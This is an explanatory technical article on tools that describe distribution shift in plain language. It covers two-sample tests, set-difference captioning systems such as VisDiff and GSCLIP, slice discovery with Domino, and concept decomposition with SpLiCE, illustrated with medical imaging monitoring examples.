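# Describing distribution shift in natural language with vision-language and language models

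## From a shift alarm to a description of the change

Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the data used to build and approve an AI system and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason for models to get worse after deployment. Statistical tests can detect many shifts automatically, but they return only a number. Since 2022, researchers have also built tools that combine language models with models that relate images to text. These tools compare the two sets of data and return sentences, such as "the photo was taken at night", that are true more often in one set than in the other, so that whoever receives a shift alarm has something to investigate.

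In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 National Health Service breast screening sites in London in the winter of 2023–24, without letting its output affect anyone's care. The system scores each case and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score passes a threshold, which the team had set on data from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. But the system still separated cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its AUROC, the probability that a random cancer scores above a random healthy breast, was 0.98 on both the old and the new data.

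A new X-ray machine was one possible cause. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. But the data used to set the threshold was eight years older than the deployment, and Kelly and colleagues also list a different mix of cases and human readers who had come to raise fewer false alarms. An operator who sees only the jump does not know whether the machine accounts for it, whether different women are coming to be screened, whether the problem affects one site or all of them, or whether the extra recalls are mistakes. The operator therefore does not know whether to move the threshold, retrain the model, call the manufacturer or wait. The team moved the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

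### What an alarm measures

Monitoring compares a deployment set, from the period under suspicion, with a reference set, from before deployment or from a later period that the operator has accepted. X denotes the input, here a mammogram, and Y the correct label, here cancer or no cancer. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed, so the images look different, but an image of a given appearance is as likely as before to show cancer. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, so cancer becomes more or less common but looks the same. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. Medical papers use different terms for some of these shifts, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls label shift "prevalence shift" and concept shift "annotation shift". Annotation shift occurs, for example, when two hospitals grade the same image on different scales. According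 to the paper, the remedy may be a slow relabelling of the data.

The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. A change in prevalence often needs only a light recalibration of the model's outputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the same recalibration can make the model much worse if the real cause is a new scanner. Their procedure sorts a detected shift into prevalence shift, covariate shift or a mixture. (Their paper prints the label-shift condition as a fixed P(Y|X), but the standard condition, and the one their prevalence estimate needs, is a fixed P(X|Y).) The type alone does not identify what changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), for example, classifies both scanners from different manufacturers and the arrival of a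 new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift.

The alarm itself usually comes from a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of examples could have come from one distribution. Raw pixels make a poor basis for this, so the test normally works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers of fixed length that a pretrained model computes from an image or a text, and similar items get lists that lie close together. A common test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a similarity function k that is near 1 for two close embeddings and near 0 for two distant ones. With r and r′ standing for different reference examples and d and d′ for different deployment examples, the estimate is

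MMD² = mean k(r, r′) + mean k(d, d′) − 2 · mean k(r, d).

Suppose that pairs within each set have an average similarity of 0.50 and pairs across the sets 0.45. Then MMD² is 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.90 = 0.10. To judge whether 0.10 is large, the test pools all the examples, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the statistic. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, took 200 images from each side and reshuffled them 999 times. The p-value is (1 + b)/1000, where b is the number of shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the original.

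This calculation cannot identify the cause of a shift. The means are taken over every pair of images and every coordinate of the embedding, and the coordinates are not labeled with what they represent. Either a new scanner or a younger set of patients could produce the 0.10. The monitor in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, which applies a different two-sample test to chest radiographs, returned p < 0.001 both when the equipment manufacturer changed and when the patients' ages changed.

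The p-value depends on the number of images as well as the size of the change, so it can't be used to measure how big the change is. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) gradually raised the share of male patients in sets of chest radiographs. With 500 images, the p-value never dropped below 0.1, however large the increase. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. Detection also depends on what the test compares. Roschewitz and colleagues tested for shifts between mammograms from different scanners. With 250 examinations, a test on the classifier's outputs detected 25% of the shifts, while tests on image embeddings from trained encoders detected at least 80%. For changes in prevalence, the test on the classifier's outputs did better.

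### Models that connect data to words

Getting from embeddings to sentences requires a model that has learned how images and language relate. Most of this work started from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map into a joint image-text embedding space. Each training step takes N images and their N texts, computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) for all N × N pairings, and adjusts the encoders to pull the N true pairs together and push the N² − N false pairs apart. Afterwards anyone can embed a new sentence and score it against any image without collecting labelled examples. The score measures how well the sentence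 matches the image, not the probability that the sentence is true, so it works best for comparing one image with another. The approach has since spread beyond captioned photographs. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) puts text, images, audio and video into a single space with a model of 744 million parameters, and *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) traces the development from CLIP to embedders built from full vision-language models.

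A vision-language model (VLM), as most people now use the term, takes in an image and writes text about it. An image encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model reads those vectors along with the user's prompt. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that the encoder in MedGemma, Google's open medical model, turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 256 vectors. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate version of the encoder, MedSigLIP, which can score medical images against text much as CLIP does. A VLM can caption an image or answer a yes-or-no question about it, but captions lose information. If the model writes "a chest X-ray" under every image, no later step that works from the captions can detect the new scanner.

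A language model such as GPT-3 continues the text it is given. If a prompt contains sentences from two groups and ends with "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", the model will write a plausible ending, but that ending is a guess based on the sentences in the prompt. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left room for about five examples from each group. Current models accept far longer prompts, but a deployment set may hold hundreds of thousands of images, and a fluent answer is no evidence that the model has taken them all into account. Most methods therefore use a proposer, which writes candidate descriptions from a small sample of both sets, and a verifier, which then scores each candidate on many individual examples.

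### The task

A candidate description y is a short statement that is true or false of a single example. Let v(x, y) say how far y holds of example x, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. The task is to find the y that maximises

s(y) = E[v(x, y)] over the deployment set − E[v(x, y)] over the reference set,

where E is the average. If "the image contains a pacemaker" holds for 60% of deployment images and 20% of reference images, its score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A statement that holds equally often in both sets scores 0, however accurate it is, so "this is an X-ray" gets nothing. The scale runs from −1 to 1. To find what has become rarer, one swaps the two sets and searches again.

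The score gives only the difference between two rates, but an operator would also want the rates themselves. A score of 0.4 can come from rates of 60% and 20%, from 40% and 0%, where something entirely new has appeared, or from 100% and 60%, where the old variety has gone. Reporting both rates along with the difference takes no extra work.

The same number also measures how well y distinguishes deployment images from reference images. Suppose we draw one image from each set at random and guess which is which using only y. If y holds for just one image, we guess that it is the deployment image. Otherwise, we toss a coin. In the pacemaker example, y holds for the deployment image alone with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and for both or neither with probability 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44. The guess is therefore correct with probability 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70. In general, for a yes-or-no v, this probability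 is 0.5 + s(y)/2, which is also the AUROC of y for separating the two sets.

The pairwise version came first. In January 2022, Zhong, Snell and colleagues posed the problem for text in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. The task was to find a description that is more often true of one distribution than the other, judged by how accurately it tells apart a random pair of samples, one from each. Their proposed uses included explaining what activates an artificial neuron and tracking public opinion from year to year. In June 2022, Zhu, Liang and Zou applied the idea to images in *GSCLIP*, calling it "dataset explanation". They objected that existing methods determined whether a shift had occurred but gave little insight into what it was. In December 2023, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues called the image task "set difference captioning" in *Describing Differences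 in Image Sets with Natural Language*, and used the difference of averages described above.

### Four claims to keep apart

Suppose a tool reports that "the image contains a pacemaker" is more often true of the new data. The tool's score bears directly on whether this difference exists and whether it is the main one. Readers may also infer that the difference explains the alarm and that there is a problem, but the score doesn't directly measure either.

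A description y is true here if s(y) is really above zero. How reliably we can judge this depends on the sample size. With 20 images from each set, a measured score of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.68; with 500 from each, it narrows to about 0.34 to 0.46. Reliability also depends on v, which in practice is another model's judgement. A verifier that mistakes every low-contrast image for a blurred one will give "the image is blurred" a high and statistically significant score when only the contrast has changed.

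Many descriptions of a change can be true at once, and some matter more than others. Dunlap and colleagues compared the "dining table" photographs in two versions of the image collection ImageNet. "Birthday party" was a valid difference, but "people posing for a picture" separated the sets better. The largest difference may still not be the one the user wants. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of comparing high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn about writing style. The description "achieves higher scores" would get a perfect 1 but be useless. An operator who compares this month's images with last year's could get an equally useless answer about the date stamp. Which difference is the main one depends on the user's purpose, so Zhong and colleagues made the user's goal part of the input.

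Finding the cause of a shift is harder than describing it, and the same paper says that its system finds correlations. When the system compared accounts of happy moments, women's accounts mentioned children or family more often than men's did. Women might mention people of all kinds more often, which would produce the same result. *The silent trial* describes a model for images of obstructed kidneys that performed much worse in a hospital trial. The team looked for differences from the training data by discussion, without a description tool. The new patients were younger, 35 weeks old on average against 61, and more of the affected kidneys were on the right, 42% against 36%. But when the team gave the model age and side as extra inputs, its AUROC improved only a little and its other measures did not change, which suggests that these differences accounted for little of the drop.

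Sometimes comparing the two sets cannot identify the cause of a shift, because the evidence is in neither of them. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an alert that page visits by younger users of a website have fallen. The alert already describes the change in plain words, but the cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which calls for waiting; a competitor's sale, which calls for retraining; or a silent change in the database format, which calls for repair. Telling these apart requires other sources, such as campaign calendars and error logs.

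A true description of a shift, even of its true cause, also does not establish that the shift harms the classifier's performance. Badea and colleagues altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, yet the monitor on the representations fired in all six trials, while the monitor on the outputs fired in none. Something similar can happen with real data. Kore and colleagues used a test that detected, with some delay, the arrival of COVID-19 among 239,235 chest radiographs from a Canadian hospital system, but the classifier's average AUROC barely changed.

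The same description can also be true of shifts that harm a model by very different amounts. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a mammography model's threshold on images from a Hologic scanner and then ran it on three other makes. "The image comes from a different manufacturer's scanner" was true of all three, and the balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed on each. They then realigned the model's scores with the old ones and measured sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than chance. Realignment raised this from 0.295 to 0.651 on the IMS Giotto scanner but hardly changed it from about 0.6 on the Siemens and GE scanners. The Giotto images also came from Hungary and the others from Britain, so the scanner was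 not the only difference.

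## Choosing and clustering the examples to compare

A proposer reads very little of the data. VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues' system for set difference captioning, gives it 20 images from each set, as does *RadDiff* (2026), which adapts VisDiff to radiology. If every deployment image has changed, any 20 are enough. But often only part of the stream has changed, for example because one clinic bought a new machine or one ward started sending patients. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, call such a difference sparse. In their example, pink cars have come into fashion and appear almost only in the newer images, but most cars in those images are still other colours.

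If 5% of the deployment images show something new, a random sample of 20 contains one of them on average, and none 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A language model is unlikely to mention something that appears in only one of the 20 images. It might if three images showed it, but only 8% of samples contain three or more such images.

### Random subsets, repeated

The simplest remedy is to draw more random subsets. Dunlap and colleagues run the proposer on several and pool the candidates. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) gives the number of rounds as three, with ten candidates from each. In the 5% example, the chance that at least one draw contains three or more of the new images rises from 8% with one round to 21% with three. Reaching 90% would take about 30 rounds, each with new captions and another language model call. If a change affects 30% of images, a single draw contains at least three affected images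 96% of the time.

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using pairs of photo sets that share a subject, such as dogs. One set also includes dogs with surfboards, and the other includes dogs with motorcycles. These distinguishing images make up about 5% to 50% of a set. Each answer is scored by the cosine similarity between its text embedding and that of the true label. For example, "pasture" scored 0.58 when the label was "horse". VisDiff averaged 0.30 over 90 pairs, and it tended to do worse when the distinguishing images were rarer.

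### Letting a classifier choose

One can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and show the proposer the examples it classifies with the highest confidence, instead of drawing examples at random. Zhong and colleagues did this for text in 2022. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model, to predict which set each text came from. They were worried that the two distributions would overlap. Five random texts from each set would then include some that don't fit even the best description, and these would confuse the proposer.

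The method works even when the classifier is poor. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that example x comes from the deployment set. If the sets are equally large and the classifier is well calibrated, then

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = p_deployment(x) / p_reference(x),

so ranking by c(x) ranks examples by how much more common their kind has become. Suppose one kind of image rises from 2% to 11% and everything else shrinks in proportion to make room. The ratio for that kind is 11/2 = 5.5, which gives c = 0.85. For all other images it is 89/98, which gives c = 0.48. A classifier with these outputs guesses the right set only 54.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin, yet the top of its ranking consists entirely of the kind that grew.

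Flora and colleagues trained a classifier of this type on CLIP embeddings, usually in under 15 seconds. They captioned the ten top-ranked images from each set and asked GPT-5-mini to describe the difference. On the same 90 pairs, the average similarity rose from 0.30 to 0.47, and rarity no longer affected it much. Three to five images per side worked nearly as well as ten. When they kept the best match among five descriptions, the average was 0.615. The results still varied a lot from pair to pair, and the differences were all everyday objects, which CLIP represents well. A classifier can't detect a faint change in X-ray texture if the embedding it was trained on doesn't capture that change.

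A classifier also learns whatever separates the sets most easily. If that is the date stamp, the examples passed to the proposer may not show a more important change. To reduce this risk, Zhong and colleagues built prompts from the top 5% of texts, the top 20% and all of them, with ten random samples at each level. Ranking only examples that the classifier did not train on also makes sense, since a large model can memorise which set an example came from.

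The main risk is treating the selected examples as typical. In the example above, the 20 top-ranked deployment images would all be of the kind that became more common, and the 20 images at the reference end of the ranking would include none. Measuring the difference on those 40 images would give a score of 1.0, when the true score is 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.09. Extreme examples also tend to combine several traits, such as a new machine, a patient lying down and wires across the chest, and a proposer may put all of them into one description that few images satisfy. Selected examples are fine for suggesting descriptions, but the rates must be measured on random samples or the full datasets. Zhong and colleagues scored their candidates on 400 random pairs, and VisDiff and *RadDiff* score theirs on the full sets.

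### Comparing like with like

A change in the mix of classes can hide other changes or be mistaken for them. Suppose tubes are visible in 60% of a hospital's intensive-care X-rays and 10% of those from ordinary wards. The reference set contains equal numbers of each, so its overall rate is 35%. In the deployment set, intensive care supplies only 20% of the images, and the ward rate has risen to 29%. The overall rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 29%, which is still about 35%. "Tubes are visible" therefore scores about 0, although the rate on the wards has almost tripled.

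The remedy is to compare within each class, or within any other group (stratum) that should stay comparable, and then average with the same weights for both sets:

s_matched(y) = Σ w_c · (rate of y in deployment class c − rate of y in reference class c).

With equal weights, the hospital example gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095. The proposer also benefits, because a prompt that contains only ward images doesn't lead it to describe the wards.

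Dunlap and colleagues' "dining table" comparison was of this kind, since both sets came from one class. They also matched sets across 200 classes, comparing drawings, paintings and other renditions with ordinary photographs from the same classes so that style would be the main difference. Truetsch and colleagues applied the idea to single objects, because a street scene contains too many things to compare as a whole. They cut out each car or pedestrian with a margin around it, marked it with a red box, and generally compared only objects of the same class.

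Matching on the true class requires labels. A monitor without them can match on records such as the site, the machine or the patient's age band. It can also match on the deployed model's predictions, but those may have shifted too. If a new scanner makes the model call healthy breasts suspicious, the "suspicious" group will include more healthy women, and the comparison will describe them. Matching also hides changes in the matched variable. Sets matched by manufacturer can't reveal a new manufacturer, so the report to the operator should list changes in the mix of manufacturers separately.

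### Clustering first, naming afterwards

The three approaches so far give the proposer better examples. Clustering can also find the part of the stream that changed before a model describes the change. This method embeds the images from both sets, clusters them together, and compares each cluster's share of one set with its share of the other. Research on language models uses similar comparisons. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes MAUVE, a measure that compares two collections of text after dividing the embedding space into cells. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) groups answers by meaning and computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share.

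Suppose each set has 10,000 chest X-rays, and one cluster grows from 200 images (2%) in the first set to 1,100 (11%) in the second. If every other cluster shrinks, the total variation distance between the two sets' cluster proportions is 0.09, which equals this cluster's gain. To name the cluster, we average its image embeddings, subtract the average over all images, and find the closest phrases in a joint image-text embedding space. Without the subtraction, the closest phrase to every cluster would be "chest X-ray". The phrases might be "X-ray taken with a portable machine", "patient lying down" and "wires across the chest". These are all consistent with X-rays taken at the bedside, where staff use portable machines, and the operator can check whether the 1,100 images come from one site.

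Suppose the cluster mixes two causes. Of the nine added percentage points, five come from a new portable machine and four from a new ward whose patients have chest drains. If the two causes correspond to directions at right angles in the embedding space, the average of the added images has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the machine direction and 0.62 with the drain direction. A vague phrase halfway between them, perhaps "seriously ill patient", would score 0.99 and rank first. The operator would get a name that identifies neither cause and a single count that combines both. If the hospital returned the machine, the cluster would fall to about 6% rather than 2%, and the operator could not tell why from the name.

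Finer clusters reduce the mixing but produce more false alarms. With 50 clusters of equal size and 1,000 images per set, the fastest-growing cluster will gain about 1.4 percentage points by chance alone. It is safer to pick the cluster on one half of the data and measure its growth on the other half.

A language model can also name a cluster. Zhong and colleagues compared each of ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences with the remaining sentences. Their system's descriptions separated the cluster from the rest with 80% accuracy, compared with 77% for descriptions by one of the researchers, though the same researcher had picked the best of the system's five suggestions. A live monitor, covered in a later section, clusters phrases instead of whole examples.

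### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) set the early pattern for clustering examples and then describing the clusters, although it addresses a related problem. It looks for slices, meaning groups of examples with a describable property in common, on which a classifier does badly. For example, a classifier that detects collapsed lungs may rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, and so miss patients who don't have one yet.

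Domino embeds the images in a joint image-text space and fits what the paper calls an error-aware mixture model. Each cluster j has a weight P(j), a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over embeddings z, a distribution over true labels y and another over the classifier's predictions ŷ. The fit maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

The outer sum runs over examples and the inner one over clusters. Expectation-maximisation, the usual algorithm for fitting mixtures, alternates between estimating which cluster each example belongs to and updating the clusters. With γ = 0, this is ordinary clustering by appearance. With a larger γ, the examples in a cluster have more similar errors but look less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, fitted 25 clusters and kept those where labels and predictions disagreed most. If 90% of a cluster's patients have a collapsed lung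 but the classifier predicts one for only 20%, the disagreement is |0.2 − 0.9| + |0.8 − 0.1| = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2.

To describe a cluster, Domino takes the cluster's average embedding and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class, which removes what the whole class has in common. It then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. The phrases come from a list prepared in advance. For ImageNet, the list was "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, and for chest X-rays it was text from 159,830 physician reports.

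Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 classifiers with a known weak slice, in photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. It found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first-choice phrase named the slice in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness, and the right name was among its top ten in 49% to 57%. Where the classifier relied on a correlated feature, like the chest drain, sorting photographs by true label and prediction found the slice more reliably than the mixture model did. CLIP's joint embedding makes the naming possible, but it found slices no better than an image-only embedding in photograph classifiers that the team had trained. It did better with simulated predictions.

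A drift monitor usually can't run Domino unchanged, because the formula uses the true label y and new data arrive without labels. *FLUX* (2025), on training across sites whose data differ, notes that a method without labels can't detect changes that depend on P(Y|X). One could replace the label in Domino with each image's origin (reference or deployment) and drop the prediction term. The model would then look for similar images that come mostly from one set. But a large γ would split even an unchanged region into a reference cluster and a deployment cluster, so the growth would have to be measured again with images assigned to clusters by appearance alone.

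### Since Domino

Most later methods still need labels. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters the mistakes of object detectors, using an embedding of each object together with its surroundings. The clustering algorithm leaves isolated mistakes ungrouped. A vision-language model then answers questions about each mistake, and GPT-3.5 generates follow-up questions and summarises the answers for the cluster.

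Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, measured how much clusters mix different groups. Their method clusters the mistakes of classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive the class from them. It clusters by those concept predictions, and it needs concept annotations as well as labels. On four datasets with known weak groups, 78% to 100% of the ten most typical members of the best-matching clusters belonged to the right group, against 41% to 86% for Domino and 5% to 21% for k-means, a standard method that uses only the embeddings. Counting all members of those clusters, the share was 66% to 95% for *CB-SLICE* and 2% to 53% for Domino. A cluster can therefore look coherent to someone who inspects ten images even though most of its members belong to other groups. K-means had no information about errors, so its low score is weak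 evidence of how well it would find growth, but it does show that clusters based on appearance need not follow the distinctions a user cares about.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* sets a stricter standard for a good cluster, which is that all its errors should have the same cause. The method groups examples by which training data influenced the model's output on them, which could separate errors that look alike but have different causes. Other methods start from statements instead of clusters. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER retrieves sentences about attributes that contribute to errors, then collects the images that lack those attributes. *GH-ESD* (2025) forms hypotheses about individual objects and tests them statistically.

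Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, object to embedding clusters because it is often unclear which concept defines a cluster, so developers don't know what new data to collect. They have safety experts list the dimensions in advance, such as a pedestrian's age or how much of the person is hidden, and use CLIP to label every image. CLIP makes mistakes, especially in poor light, so they correct for them. Suppose a detector misses 30% of the pedestrians that CLIP labels "partly hidden" and 10% of the others, and that CLIP is right about 80% of the first group and 90% of the second. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the true miss rate for partly hidden pedestrians is (0.30 × 0.9 − 0.10 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or about 36%. The labelling step needs no ground truth for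 the detector's task, so a drift monitor could use it too, but the monitor would only find changes along the dimensions listed in advance.

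## Measuring change along a list of concepts

Experts can write down a few dozen dimensions by hand. With a joint image-text embedding, a monitor can instead score thousands of concepts in both sets and report those whose scores moved most. Let z̄_dep and z̄_ref be the average image embeddings of the deployment and reference sets, and let t be the text embedding of a concept such as "chest drain". The average of many dot products with t equals the dot product of the average with t, so the concept's average score has changed by

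(z̄_dep − z̄_ref) · t.

The monitor embeds each image once, and each additional concept requires one text embedding and one dot product. By contrast, asking a vision-language model about 15,000 concepts in each of 20,000 images would require 300 million answers.

Unlike s(y), this score is not a difference in rates, so a small rise could mean either that more images show a chest drain or that the drains are more prominent in the images that show them. The score is good enough to rank concepts, but the top-ranked ones still need checking on individual images.

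### GSCLIP

GSCLIP, a system from Zhu and colleagues, has a generator that makes the list and a selector that scores it. The generator fills templates with words from the dataset's own annotations, which gives sentences like "a photo of a male with black hair". It also gives GPT-2, an early language model, openings such as "a photo of a cat that is" and collects every continuation above a certain probability. GPT-2 receives no information about the images, so the sentences it produces depend on the kind of object and not on what changed.

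The selector takes each candidate, say "a photo of a cat with grass", and writes its negation, "a photo of a cat without grass". CLIP embeds both sentences, and the selector subtracts the second embedding from the first to get a difference vector D. For every image, with embedding E, it then computes

P = |E · D|.

This gives one list of P values for each set. A t-test compares the gap between the two averages with the variation expected by chance, and the selector ranks the candidates by p-value, smallest first. Since it scores every candidate on the same images, this is nearly the same as ranking by the gap relative to the spread. GSCLIP treats p < 0.05 as a real difference, but about 185 of 3,700 candidates would pass that threshold by chance, a problem discussed in the section on checking descriptions.

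Zhu and colleagues tested GSCLIP on 100 random pairs of image sets from MetaShift, a collection that sorts photographs by their main object and by what appears with it. Both sets in a pair showed the same main object. When the candidate sentences came only from templates (about 66 per object), the top-ranked sentence was correct for 30% of pairs (Acc@1), and at least one of the top five was correct for 63% (Acc@5). On a companion collection about attributes, such as colour, the figures were 34% and 71%.

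The scoring was lenient because a sentence counted as correct if it contained the label word of either set. For indoor cats against outdoor cats, both "indoor" and "outdoor" were correct. If two of 66 candidates are acceptable, five random picks will include at least one of them 15% of the time, so 63% is still a good result. But the attribute collection had only about 14 candidates per object, so five random picks would succeed 60% of the time, and GSCLIP's 71% is not much better.

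Adding GPT-2's sentences made the list thousands of entries long, and Acc@5 on MetaShift fell from 63% to 46%, or to 54% if synonyms of the label words also counted as correct. Zhu and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign that GPT-2's sentences were stronger, since they outranked the template ones. It could also mean that wrong sentences outranked right ones. The paper's comparison with a list of frequent Wikipedia words is better evidence for GPT-2, because that list reached only 42% with synonyms counted.

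### Direction and negation

The absolute value in GSCLIP's formula discards the direction of the change. Suppose E · D is about +0.03 for cats on grass and −0.03 for other cats, and that grass appears in 80% of the first set and 20% of the second. The averages of E · D then differ clearly, at +0.018 and −0.018. But P is about 0.03 for every image in both sets, so the t-test detects no difference. If E · D has the same sign for nearly all the images, the test can still detect the difference, but when that sign is negative, the set with more grass gets the smaller P. Either way, the operator cannot tell from the ranked list whether cats on grass have appeared or disappeared. Dropping the absolute value and reporting the sign would fix this.

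Negation is a harder problem because CLIP largely ignores it. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had models choose the right description of an image from four that differed in what they affirmed or denied. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer affirmed something and 3% when it denied something. Random guessing would get 25%. CLIP did worse than chance because most models tended to choose sentences that denied an object in the picture. For example, "this image does not include a dog" matches a photograph of a dog well because it contains the word "dog", and "not" makes little difference.

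Increasing model size from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not improve results, and newer embedding models such as SigLIP did no better. On chest X-rays, the accuracy of two medical models dropped by 15.8% and 33.2% when the options included a negation. Training on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised recall on negated searches by 10%. *NegVQA* (2025) also found significant limitations across 20 vision-language models that write answers, with performance first falling and then rising as models grew. This suggests the largest current models may handle negation better, but GSCLIP and its successors use embeddings rather than written answers.

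For GSCLIP, this means that the subtraction can remove the concept it should measure. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, put "not" in front of thousands of concepts and found an average cosine similarity of 0.87 between each concept and its negation. If "with grass" and "without grass" both have a strong grass component, it mostly cancels in D, and what remains depends on how CLIP encodes "without". Zhu and colleagues also tried subtracting the plain sentence "a photo of a cat", which leaves the grass component in, and it worked about as well. This is the safer choice, and a monitor never needs the negated sentence, because the score for "grass" falls when grass becomes rarer.

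### Splitting an image into words

Scoring each concept separately produces repetitive reports. If wheelchairs become more common, "wheelchair", "hospital bed" and "patient transport" will all rise, because their embeddings are close together. SpLiCE, the method that Bhalla and colleagues propose, makes the concepts compete. Its vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of images and texts from the web, after removal of near-duplicates. SpLiCE approximates each image embedding z by a weighted sum of a few of these concepts. If the columns of the matrix C are the concept embeddings and w is the list of weights, it solves

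minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer concepts. Bhalla and colleagues chose λ, usually 0.2 to 0.3, so that 5 to 20 concepts remained for each image. They ruled out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. To describe a whole set, they averaged the weights over its images.

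Suppose an image embedding points exactly in the direction of "wheelchair", and "hospital bed" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. Plain scoring gives the two concepts scores of 1.0 and 0.8. With λ = 0.25, SpLiCE gives "wheelchair" a weight of 0.75 and "hospital bed" a weight of zero, because "wheelchair" alone can account for the embedding.

The competition among concepts can also hide a change. Nouns dominate the decompositions, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect that a noun often takes the place of an adjective, since "lemon" is a shorter way to express "yellow" and "fruit". If a stream of photographs came to include more lemons, canaries and taxis, the weights of those three nouns might rise while the weight of "yellow" hardly changed. It therefore makes sense to look at both the plain scores and the sparse weights.

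### The gap between images and texts

SpLiCE needs a correction before it can work, because CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of their shared space. Bhalla and colleagues measured this on captioned everyday photographs from the MSCOCO collection. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but near zero between an image and a caption. The images therefore form one narrow cone and the texts another. Adding up text embeddings with positive weights gives a vector near the text cone, which can't come close to an image embedding.

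The correction is to centre both kinds of embedding. SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from every image and the average concept embedding from every concept, then rescales each result to length one:

z = (z_img − μ_img) / ‖z_img − μ_img‖.

After centring, all three average similarities are about zero. Centring seems to remove little meaning. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image, they got words like "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photographs in general. Without centring, their decompositions were worse on all three of their measures.

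Centring the images barely changes the plain scores at the start of this section, because subtracting the same vector from both averages leaves their difference unchanged. Centring the texts has a small effect. If the new images lie closer to the text cone as a whole, every concept appears to rise, and subtracting the average concept removes that shared rise without changing the order of the concepts.

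The choice of average matters more in a specialised field. If one subtracts the average everyday photograph from a chest X-ray, much of what remains will just indicate that the image is an X-ray. It would be better to subtract the reference set's average from both the reference and deployment images. Centring each set on its own average would remove much of the difference that the monitor is meant to detect.

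Centring does not always help, though. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) subtract the average text embedding in a method for explaining image classifiers, and adjust the concept vectors so that related ones, such as "baldness" and "male", no longer overlap. They report that with some models these steps are unnecessary or add noise. A team that changes its embedding model should therefore retest the correction.

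### Yellow cars and convertibles

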